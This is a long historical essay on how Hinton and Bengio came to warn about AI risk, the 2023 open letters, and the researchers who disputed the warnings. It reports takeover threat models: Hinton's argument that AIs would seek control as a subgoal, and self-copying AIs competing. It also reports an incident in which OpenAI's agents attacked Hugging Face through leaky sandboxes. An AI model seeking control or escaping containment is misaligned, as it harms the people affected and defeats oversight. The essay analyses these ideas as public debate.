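Hinton gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a puzzle that was harder to answer from memory. He told it that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow. This works, though most people would simply paint them white. He compared this kind of reasoning to "an IQ of like 80 or 90" in a talk at an MIT conference on 3 May, which Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* transcribes.

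The joke can't have been enough to make Hinton speak out, because in May 2023 he dated it to "a year or two ago", and he had given no warning in 2022. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he told the story differently, recalling a "eureka month or two" in which PaLM, ChatGPT and a new thought about digital computers came together. The 2023 version is probably more accurate, since he gave it much closer to the events.

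In the podcast, Hinton also said that Google had systems very similar to ChatGPT a year before it came out, and that seeing them had a big effect on him. So for about a year, he had better evidence of rapid progress than almost anyone outside the company.

### Digital and biological intelligence

Hinton's new thought came from a project about saving energy. A brain runs on about 30 watts, while training a large model takes about a megawatt, roughly 33,000 times as much. Near the end of his time at Google, he was looking for a way to run language models on analog hardware, which would use much less power. Analog devices differ slightly from one another, as brains do, so the weights learned on one are of no use to another. Digital computers need more energy and very precise manufacturing, but two of them can run exactly the same network.

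This allows them to share what they learn. Hinton asked his audience at MIT to imagine 10,000 copies of one model, each studying a different part of the data. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and then all of them apply the average of those changes, so every copy benefits from what the others have seen. "People can't do that," he said, as quoted in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. If he learned a lot about quantum mechanics, he explained, getting someone else to understand it would be a long and painful process.

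In *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview, Hinton told Lazarus (2023) that for 49 of his 50 years working on neural networks, he had assumed that brains were better and that his programs were "wimpy attempts" to imitate them. Now he thought the programs might have the better way of learning. He estimated that a large language model has about a trillion connections and a person about 100 trillion, yet the model holds perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge. That would be 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection.

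Those figures show that models store a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that models learn better, because models are trained on far more text than any person reads. A 75-year-old has lived for about 2.4 billion seconds, so they have about 40,000 connections for every second of experience. Brains may be good at learning a lot from a few examples, while models may be good at packing many examples into little space. Hinton liked to say that a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice patterns that one who had seen a thousand would miss. This is true, but human doctors become competent after seeing far fewer than 100 million patients.

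### How much faster machines can share

Bengio, who credits the argument to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023, puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits a second. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, contains 16 trillion bits. Passing them on by speech at that rate would take about 13,000 years. Hinton's figures for human communication have varied, but machines are so much faster that the variation hardly matters.

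| Who is communicating | Bits a second | Time needed for 16 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| People, according to Hinton in 2025 | 10 | 51,000 years |
| People, according to Bengio in 2023 | 39 | 13,000 years |
| People, according to Hinton in 2023 | "Hundreds" (taken here as 300) | 1,700 years |
| Copies of a model, at the low end of Hinton's "trillions" | 1 trillion | 16 seconds |

The comparison counts the bits in a message but ignores their value. People can teach quantum mechanics without listing the connections in their brains because the listener already knows most of what each sentence refers to. For the same reason, a warning of a few dozen bits that a bridge has collapsed can save a driver's life. The figure for machines is also misleading. Copies of a model start out identical, so the receiving copy would already have most of the 16 trillion bits and would gain only the latest changes.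 People also have writing, which lets millions learn from one explanation, though each of them still has to read it at a human pace.

Averaging weights works only between copies of the same model. GPT-4 and PaLM could not do it, because a given connection does a different job in each. Different models have to exchange text, as people do, or use distillation, a technique Hinton worked on at Google for transferring what a large network has learned to a small one. Together, 10,000 copies that train for a day learn roughly what a single copy would learn in 10,000 days, or 27 years. The copies learn much faster, but they can't learn anything that one copy couldn't learn given enough time.

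The idea was already decades old. Good had suggested in 1962 that machines could do without speech, which is slow, and anyone could have copied the weights of the small networks that Hinton trained in the 1980s. Those networks could do so little that nobody had reason to fear copies of them. The argument became alarming only once PaLM and GPT-4 had shown what large networks could do. It then gave Hinton a reason to think that systems that were catching up with people would go on to surpass them.

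It does not show that such systems would want to take control. Hinton conceded at MIT that machines have no built-in drives because they did not evolve, which was Zador and LeCun's main point in 2019. He answered, as Russell had, that a machine able to set its own subgoals would find control useful for almost any goal. He also told Lazarus that evolution might begin later. He said that if there were several advanced AIs and one began copying itself, the one that made the most copies would replace the others, and being nice to people might not help it do so. He gave no evidence that this would happen, and the scenario assumes that people would let the copying continue.

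### Hinton's forecast

Hinton's statements before 2023 largely confirm that it was his forecast that changed. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes a March 2023 CBS interview in which he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 years or less. In May he told The New York Times that he had thought it "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to The Millennial Source's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023). The two versions differ a little, but both are compatible with his 2015 forecast of no sooner than 2070, which was 47 years away in 2023.

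Another of his recollections fits the record less well. He told Lazarus, "I'd always kind of ignored the existential threat", but in 2015 he had already doubted that people could control advanced AI, and had used the same comparison with a mother and baby that he now used with Lazarus. He had thought about the danger and set it aside because it was distant. He was more exact in the 2025 podcast, saying that other people had recognised the risk 20 years earlier, but that he had recognised only in the last few years that it was real and "might be coming quite soon".

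Hinton has also described his regrets in different ways. The New York Times reported that a part of him regretted his life's work, but he told Lazarus that he did not really have regrets, because doing the work had been wise at the time. In December 2025, Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, reported a distinction that reconciles the two accounts, between guilty regret for something a person knew was wrong when they did it and hindsight regret for something that turned out badly. Hinton says he feels no guilty regret.

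This defence is convincing for the 1980s, when his networks could do very little, but less so for the years after 2015, when he kept working despite the doubts he had expressed. He also says that someone else would have done the work, and that without him AI would have arrived only a week or two later. That may be true of the research, but it is much less true of a warning, because very few people could have given one with his authority.

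### Why Hinton left Google

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Hinton was leaving Google and could now speak freely about the risks of AI. He had told the company in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. On 2 May he told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", Korn reports in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. He had already said on Twitter that Google had acted very responsibly and that he had not left in order to criticise it, so the phrase did not refer to misconduct by the company.

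Hinton gave other reasons the same week. *Why 'godfather' of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out*, a Financial Times article published in the Irish Times, reports that an unnamed academic colleague had convinced him to speak. Bennett and Cuevas recorded another explanation for the PBS NewsHour.

| When and where | Hinton's explanation |
|---|---|
| May 2023, Lazarus | He was 75 and found technical work harder; he could praise Google more credibly from outside; working for any organisation brings "inevitable self-censorship" |
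| 3 May 2023, MIT conference | He was 75 and his memory was getting worse; he had changed his mind about brains and computers |
| May 2023, The Irish Times | An academic colleague had convinced him to speak out |
| 5 May 2023, Bennett and Cuevas | He could have spoken freely at Google, but "you tend to self-censor" |
| June 2025, The Singju Post | He mainly wanted to retire; he chose the date so that he could talk freely at the MIT conference |
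| December 2025, Zhao | He had always planned to retire at 75; he chose the date so that he could talk freely to The New York Times |

These accounts mostly fit together. Hinton left because of his age, and he timed his departure so that he could speak. The interview and the conference were only two days apart, so it hardly matters which he had in mind. He had put his age first both at MIT and in the Spectator, so he did not invent the retirement later to make the story less dramatic. His emphasis did change, from retirement as one reason among several in 2023 to retirement as the main reason by 2025. Reporters had preferred to say that he gave up his job to warn the world.

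Nobody at Google seems to have told Hinton to keep quiet. He said in the podcast that the company had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and that he could have done whatever he liked there. But "you kind of censor yourself," he said, because it feels wrong to damage your employer even if you could get away with it. He had given much the same explanation two years earlier, in May 2023, when he told PBS that it was not honest to take a company's money and then ignore its interests.

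Hinton did not stay silent about loss of control for long. He said he had decisively changed his mind a couple of months before May 2023, and in March, while still at Google, he discussed the risk on CBS. According to a CNBC report of that interview, reproduced in a reader's comment on The Bulwark, he was asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity and replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." After leaving Google, he told Lazarus there was a significant chance of it. He declined to give a number, but when pressed, he said that with two possibilities and very little understanding, one should say 50 per cent. By 2025 he often said 10 to 20 per cent, which he called a gut feeling.

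The March remark sounds like the self-censorship Hinton describes. But when PBS asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier, he answered, "Not much, really." Leaving Google seems to have made him blunter without changing his message much. It also made people listen, because his resignation put him on the front page of The New York Times.

Hinton's loyalty to employers had kept him quiet for much longer on other subjects. When more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against the company's work for the Pentagon, Hinton agreed with them but did not sign. He spoke privately to Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, who said he was a bit upset about it too. Hinton had held such views for decades. Bengio told The Irish Times that Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in 1987 partly because much of his funding came from the US military. Bengio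 had expected Hinton to resign from Google. He said Hinton could have stayed and spoken out but was too loyal to do so.

Hinton had joined Google for the money. He has a son with learning difficulties and wanted several million dollars to provide for him for life, so when Hinton was 65, he and two students sold their company to Google for $44 million. By 2023 he no longer needed a salary, though he still had money in AI companies, including Cohere, which builds language models.

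### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio had no big technology company to be loyal to. He is the only one of the three Turing Award winners who never took a job with one, as an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted. His August 2023 essay is the most detailed account any of the pioneers has given of changing his mind.

Bengio had long ignored the uses of his science, but he started to think about its effects on society about ten years before he wrote the essay, when companies began to take over deep learning. He thought mostly about the good it could do, and worked on drug discovery, climate change and ways to reduce bias. He understood Russell's book, but it did not change his course because he had "not fully digested what it meant emotionally for me and my own career".

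He also had reasons to stay calm, which he says were common among AI researchers. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also thought human-level AI would probably be so unlike existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

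Nearly all of this depended on the first belief. If human-level AI is close, it will probably resemble existing systems, people can start work on making it safe, and there may be little time to enjoy the benefits first. When Bengio changed his forecast, his other reasons for calm became much weaker too.

He writes that it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge might be dangerous or whether some code should not be available to everyone. This is hard to take literally, because OpenAI had started a loud argument about these questions in 2019, when it withheld GPT-2. He may mean that he never asked them about his own work.

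When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some incoherent answers, which suggested that it still lacked what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. He had spent years trying to give neural networks these abilities and had argued in his papers that the field was missing some of the necessary ingredients.

Within a month or two he was more impressed by how often ChatGPT succeeded. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although as far as he could tell its developers had mainly added computing power and data without fundamentally changing the design. He had also been working for more than two years on a training method that he thought might close the rest of the gap. Since scale was already producing some of the missing abilities and he had an idea for supplying others, he concluded that human-level AI could not be centuries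 away and cut his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

Counted from August 2023, that range runs from 2028 to 2043. It leaves only a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI will arrive sooner, later or never. This was very confident for someone whose previous forecast had just failed, and the essay asks researchers to avoid overconfident statements. He had much better grounds for expecting human-level AI sooner than he once had than for giving such a narrow range.

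### What Bengio feared first

Bengio first warned the public in March 2023, when he signed an open letter about AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. At that time he seems to have been more concerned about misuse than about loss of control. In the essay, he explains that language models had absorbed a lot of knowledge about people and society, which malicious users might exploit. They could redirect a harmless model to their own purposes at almost no cost and with little skill. A program called AutoGPT had also shown how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. He describes his decision to sign first, and only then says that he began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

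Bengio's statements to reporters at the time support this order. On 3 May he told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but that his main concern was the use of AI to destabilise democracies, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. By late August he was telling Time that it was like learning you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He had also mentioned long-term dangers in May, so this was a change of emphasis, though a large one.

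Bengio's later accounts made the change sound more sudden. His essay describes doubts that grew gradually over a winter and a spring. Time reported that he had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered ChatGPT, but that he took months to adjust. In an October 2026 open letter urging employees to leave the frontier companies, Bengio (2026) wrote that when ChatGPT came out "the cognitive dissonance became too much", and that "at that moment" he felt he had no choice. The essay is the best guide to the sequence, because he wrote it less than a year after the events and included the unflattering detail that he had first looked for reasons to dismiss ChatGPT.

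The press also simplified Bengio's story. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never used the word and was only trying to explain how hard it was to question work on which he had built his career and identity.

Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Agreement between two such researchers is some evidence for their view, but they had reacted to the same few systems in the same few months. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a false impression of how close human-level AI was, both men would have been misled. Bengio had also taken the point about digital computers from Hinton's talk.

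### Motivated reasoning

In the letter of October 2026, Bengio is much harsher about the years before ChatGPT. He admits that he "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues" who said that AI researchers were building something unsafe. He says he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, and fell into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing the work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would necessarily find a solution in time.

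In his 2023 essay, he had already written that people tend to brush aside painful thoughts or take comfort in reassuring arguments. But he also presented his old forecast there as an honest mistake that most of his field shared. By 2026 he was describing it as a belief he had needed to hold.

Bengio comes across better in the record of the 2019 debate than in his own letter. He took Russell's case seriously and did not claim that others would necessarily solve the problem, so he hardly minimised the argument in public, though he may have thought differently in private. He did not change his own research in 2019, however, and motivated reasoning could explain that.

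It is hard to test whether Bengio was right about his motives. His confession is more credible because it is embarrassing, and because his account of ChatGPT shows him testing the bad news harder than he had tested the reassuring arguments. On the other hand, many people whose life's work was not at stake also thought human-level AI was distant, and Bengio abandoned the belief within months when the evidence changed. But people can hold a belief for years because it suits them and still give it up when the evidence becomes overwhelming. Bengio also had a reason to describe his own case as clearly and dramatically as he could, because he was asking the employees to consider whether they were deceiving themselves as he had.

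In the letter he wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to those who warned them much earlier. He does not name these people or say what he would have done differently.

### The critics of their timing

Hinton drew most of the criticism. Olson (2023) argued in *AI's 'Godfather' Should Have Spoken Up Sooner*, a Bloomberg column of 2 May 2023, that his warning would have been more effective several years earlier, when researchers who could not fall back on retirement were "ringing the same alarm bells". She suggested that his fame might have protected him from retaliation. She took his 2015 remark that the prospect of discovery was too sweet as a sign that he had long been worried. She also disputed his praise for Google, arguing that a responsible company has to be open as well as careful and that Google had stifled criticism from its own staff.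 Hinton declined to answer her questions.

Margaret Mitchell, who lost her job at Google after Gebru did, told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there. She thought it was a privilege to "worry about something farther off" and skip over the discrimination, hate speech and sexual abuse imagery that were already hurting people.

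Meredith Whittaker had helped organise the protests against Google's Pentagon contract and left the company in 2019. She says Google forced her out, but Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said she had not seen him at any rally and that he had not defended colleagues who were losing their jobs. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that those who stay silent when a company punishes critics are "tacitly endorsing" the punishment.

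Gebru made the same complaint in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), saying that Hinton was nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. Hinton replied that he had had no dealings with her at Google and decided not to comment because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about the matter. He had also told CNN that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI taking over. When Rolling Stone asked if he stood by this, he said that bias and discrimination were happening now and people needed to confront them urgently, but that digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat.

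Olson's alarm bells were warnings about different risks. Gebru and Mitchell had warned about bias, energy use and unchecked data, while Russell, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, none of whom worked at Google, had warned about loss of control. Hinton's late change of forecast explains why he had not warned about superintelligence earlier, but not why he stayed out of the dispute over Gebru's paper, which was about existing systems. Even before his forecast changed, he could have repeated in public the doubts about control that he expressed in 2015.

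Hinton could have supported Gebru without agreeing with her. He could have objected when executives told researchers to withdraw a paper that had passed review, and left open who was right about her dismissal. More than 2,000 of his colleagues at Google signed a protest. Hinton has described a general reluctance to damage his employer, which would have applied here too, though he has not said that loyalty to Google kept him quiet in this case.

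Whittaker's account of Hinton's silence also leaves out his conversation with Brin about the Pentagon contract, which she could not have seen. Hinton said afterwards that Google was not pursuing the work, and he seemed to think the conversation had mattered. But thousands of employees had protested publicly, and nobody can tell how much difference the conversation made. Even if it helped to change the policy, it did not protect the people who had protested openly.

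Hinton told CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker answered that this was true "if personal ease is your metric", but that employees have more power when they refuse the work together. She may be right about stopping a particular contract, but Hinton's resignation reached the public better than anything he had said as an employee. It also impressed some people still at the companies. Catherine Olsson, who worked at Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that she often thought about when she would quit, and that she could already tell his move would influence her.

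The critics also thought that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from present harms. Hinton told Bennett and Cuevas that he did not want to distract from those harms, only to add another danger to the list. He thought rival countries might find it easier to cooperate on preventing a machine takeover than on other risks, since a takeover would threaten all of them.

Whittaker did not accept that there was such a danger. She saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and said that people could still unplug the servers. But Hinton's argument does not depend on consciousness, and he had told Bennett and Cuevas that he did not want to confuse the issue with it. Unplugging is a better objection, but it holds only if people would notice the danger in time, which Wiener had doubted in 1960. When Lazarus raised the same objection, Hinton smiled and paraphrased the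 computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

When the podcast's host remarked in 2025 that many people in the industry would speak about the dangers only in private, Hinton said he had an advantage over them because he was older and unemployed and could say what he liked. This came close to agreeing with his critics on one point, since Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker had spoken without that advantage.

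## 2023: the open letters and the colleagues who disagreed

Between late March and the end of May 2023, AI researchers issued three public statements about the technology's risks. Bengio signed two, Hinton signed one and LeCun signed none. Several prominent people who did not sign explained publicly why they disagreed, and Bengio answered most of their arguments in writing.

### What the statements asked for

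The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, demanded much more in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The new letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules to ensure that new systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter named dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". It also quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that this point had arrived.

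Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers by 29 March, and the total eventually passed 31,000. Besides Bengio, the Future of Life Institute listed Russell, Selman, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the most prominent. The signers also included the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Leahy had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2. A pause would have stopped OpenAI while letting companies with weaker models catch up, so some signers could have benefited from it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

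The list included fake signatures for LeCun and Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The organisers then began to verify new signatures.

The central demand was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the limit as covering models "larger than GPT-4". That is a different test, because a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one.

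Hinton did not sign the pause letter. When he left Google, he told The New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He had already changed his mind about the danger by March, so this reluctance was at least part of the reason he did not sign. In the same interview he said companies should not scale up their systems further until they knew whether they could control them, which is close to what the letter asked for. But he might not have signed in any case, because he doubted that anyone could enforce a halt when companies and countries could work on AI in secret.

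In April, AAAI published a letter from 19 of its past, present and incoming presidents, who wanted to offer "a balanced perspective". They praised AI's contributions to cancer screening, weather forecasting and the study of proteins, and listed its risks as errors, bias, loss of privacy, lost jobs and new tools for "bad actors". They asked governments to fund research on large models, regulate applications "insightfully" and stop criminal uses, and asked companies to give university researchers access to their models. Some of these requests would have benefited the signers' own profession. They also called for more work on safety and AI's longer-term effects, but did not mention a pause, superintelligence or extinction.

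Only AAAI's leaders signed its letter, so a missing name isn't evidence of what a researcher outside that group thought. The signers disagreed about the subjects the letter left out. Selman had just signed the pause letter, and Horvitz would sign the statement on extinction in May. Another signer, Feigenbaum, had called AI "eons away" in 2015. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman's panel had proposed reassuring the public about loss of control. The AAAI letter offered no such reassurance, perhaps because its signers could no longer agree on one.

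The third statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence released on 30 May. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that day that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, followed by Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei. Russell, Norvig, Sutskever, Legg and Suleyman also signed, as did professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that LeCun was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who did not sign.

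The organisers wrote in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. Knowledge is common when everyone has it and knows that everyone else has it. Researchers may each worry in private but assume that their colleagues would think the worry foolish, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. It is harder to keep making that mistake after seeing a list of signatories with Hinton's name at the top.

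The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy. People who put the chance of extinction at one per cent and people who put it at fifty could both sign it, and Altman could sign without slowing OpenAI down. The sentence is still better evidence of what the signers believed than the 2015 letter, which never mentioned extinction.

### LeCun: an engineering problem

LeCun gave his reasons to The Hub in June, before a public debate in Toronto against Bengio and Tegmark. He compared AI safety to making jet engines safe, which nobody could have done in 1930, before the engines existed. Nobody had yet invented a design for human-level AI either. Once engineers had a design, he said, they would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer where they could switch the program off, and improve them gradually. If they could not make the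 systems safe, they would not build them, just as people had given up on nuclear-powered cars.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio answered an imaginary sceptic who made almost the same comparison, but with the Wright brothers' aeroplane instead of the jet engine. He admitted that he used to think "exactly like this", but he now thought ChatGPT had taken AI well past that stage, and that human-level AI might well be a language model with better reasoning added. Governments could also require licences, audits and tests for dangerous abilities without knowing the final design. These are good replies to the claim that safety work was premature, but they do not show that language models were the right starting point, and Bengio agreed that fundamental pieces were missing.

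The example of nuclear cars was a less convincing answer to him. People can decide not to build something dangerous only if they recognise the danger and are willing to give up the benefits. Bengio pointed out that physicists tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 even though they were not entirely sure it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. AI companies also fear losing their business to a rival that goes ahead.

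LeCun's other main argument was that people would build machines "to be subservient to us". He had said in 2019 that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and he now added that orangutans have no such drive and that the cleverest people are not generally the ones who want to lead. Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that five or ten years earlier he might also have said that we would simply build machines to do what we want. He had since concluded that nobody knew how to do this safely enough. Even if someone found a method, others might not use it, because a few people want machines that are independent of humans and have interests of their own.

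LeCun thought that good people could defend themselves against anyone who misused AI, because they are more numerous and better funded and would have more powerful systems. Bengio agreed that safe AI could help with defence, but worried about one group discovering an improvement that puts its system far ahead of all the others.

The FAQ includes a poll that helps to show what these disagreements are worth. Bengio asks the reader to estimate four probabilities:

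- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D). The part in square brackets is the chance that B, C or both will happen, assuming they are independent. The numbers below are invented.

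| View | A | B | C | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 7.5% |
| Expects superhuman AI much later | 2% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.3% |
| Trusts designers to prevent misalignment | 50% | 50% | 1% | 80% | 5% |
| Also trusts the defences | 50% | 50% | 1% | 99% | 0.3% |

Making machines obedient reduces the risk by only a third in this example, because people can still give an obedient machine a catastrophic goal. LeCun's optimism therefore also depends on his claim about defences. A later date greatly reduces the risk, but only over the ten years the poll covers.

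LeCun also conceded to The Hub that systems like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and would remain so if somebody scaled them up to human level, which he did not think possible. He bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable designs. He had such a design in mind, but nobody had built it, and he said "we don't know if it works". So he and Bengio agreed that a human-level language model would be dangerous, and LeCun was calm largely because he did not expect one.

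### Ng: hype and regulation

Andrew Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that large companies were stoking exaggerated fears to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). Ng put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at about one in 10 million.

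The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with hundreds of lawyers can comply with a licensing scheme more easily than a start-up can, and the heads of three leading laboratories had signed the May statement. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, and commercial interest does not explain all the warnings. Wiener and Good had no AI products to protect. Bengio noted that more than 100 professors had also signed the statement, and he warned against rules that would concentrate power in a few companies.

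Ng's estimate is more useful than the 2009 panel's "low likelihood" because it can be compared with other people's. With eight billion people alive, a chance of one in 10 million means an expected 800 deaths over a century, which would hardly justify restricting a technology that might save many more. Hinton's later estimate of at least ten per cent is at least a million times higher. Szilard's kind of caution can't resolve a difference that large, because how much caution is justified also depends on the probability. But an estimate as low as Ng's needs very strong evidence that people would keep control of superhuman machines, and the companies' motives are not evidence of that.

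### Gebru and Bender: the harms already happening

The organisers of the pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of the risks from "human-competitive intelligence". Its authors objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking machine-made images and text, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, for drawing attention to imaginary minds and away from exploited workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and the growing power of a few firms.

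They also thought that such warnings helped the companies by making their chatbots sound more impressive than they were. People who believe a chatbot might end civilisation may put too much trust in one that makes things up. Describing a program as an agent, they argued, also hides the people responsible for it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and designs and to answer for what their products generate.

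Gebru and her colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the present harms. It asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda, and it called for legal liability and for help in coping with economic disruption. They were right, though, that it offered nothing to the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies, and a six-month pause in training larger models would not have helped those workers.

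Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, responded to the charge that such warnings were a distraction when he released the May statement. He said societies can manage several risks at once, so it was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'" (NPR, 2023). Bengio asked whether we should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts. He argued that audits, monitoring and regulation would help with both present and future harms, and that fear of extinction had done more than anything before it to interest governments in these measures.

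These replies show that the two concerns are compatible in principle. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether one actually takes attention from the other. Even a distracting argument can be correct. Gebru and her colleagues dismissed the larger risks as hypothetical, and critics often told Bengio that his fears were speculative. He answered in Obsolete that speculation was unavoidable, because nobody can collect statistics on how often humanity has gone extinct.

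### Where they stood in late 2026

Ng has hardly changed his view. In September 2026, just after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off a new wave of warnings, he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", and again accused the industry of stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin reported that The Next Web had looked into the wave and found people imitating one another rather than a coordinated campaign. She also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act covers loss of control in the same paragraph as the practical risks that Ng wants to put first.

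In January, when Bengio announced a board for his research organisation, LawZero, Fortune (2026) reported that he had become more hopeful about a technical solution. He had written in the FAQ that machines with no goals, which only answered questions, could be useful and safe, although someone could easily turn one into an agent. He has continued to warn of the dangers, and CBS News headlined a November interview with him *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

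LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds systems that learn from video and other data about the physical world. Brown University (2026) reported in April that the company had raised over $1 billion, and that LeCun called the industry's expectation of human-level large language models (LLMs) "complete BS". He does expect machines to surpass people. "We will have superintelligence, no doubt," he said in ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, "but not through LLMs."

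LeCun's bet that language models would disappear by mid-2028 looks poor, since the leading companies still build on them. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI mostly repeats what people already know, except in mathematics and software. These are large exceptions, because developers need both to build better AI. He also said that developers could train language models not to give dangerous answers, a more reassuring view than in 2023, when he called the models "intrinsically unsafe".

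That July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he considered "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do," he said, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

LeCun may well be right about the cause. People recovered from the attack, and better engineering might have prevented it. But in 2023 he had expected sandboxes to keep people safe while they learned to build more intelligent machines, and one of the richest AI companies had failed to build a good sandbox. Wiener's warning, too, was about machines that do exactly what someone has asked. LeCun's explanation also supports the argument by Gebru and her colleagues that the builders are accountable.

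### Whether the split is about dates

Bengio thinks people exaggerate his disagreement with LeCun. Owen reports in *AI's existential risks* that Bengio believes they both accept that an existential risk is possible, but differ over when it might arrive and whether industry can contain it. Bengio thinks the agreement matters more, because even the possibility of such a disaster justifies caution.

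Timing mattered in the 2023 debate. LeCun told The Hub that Hinton's alarm had followed from his shorter forecast for the arrival of intelligent machines. But he added that some people who had long thought about the consequences still did not believe an intelligent machine would want to dominate.

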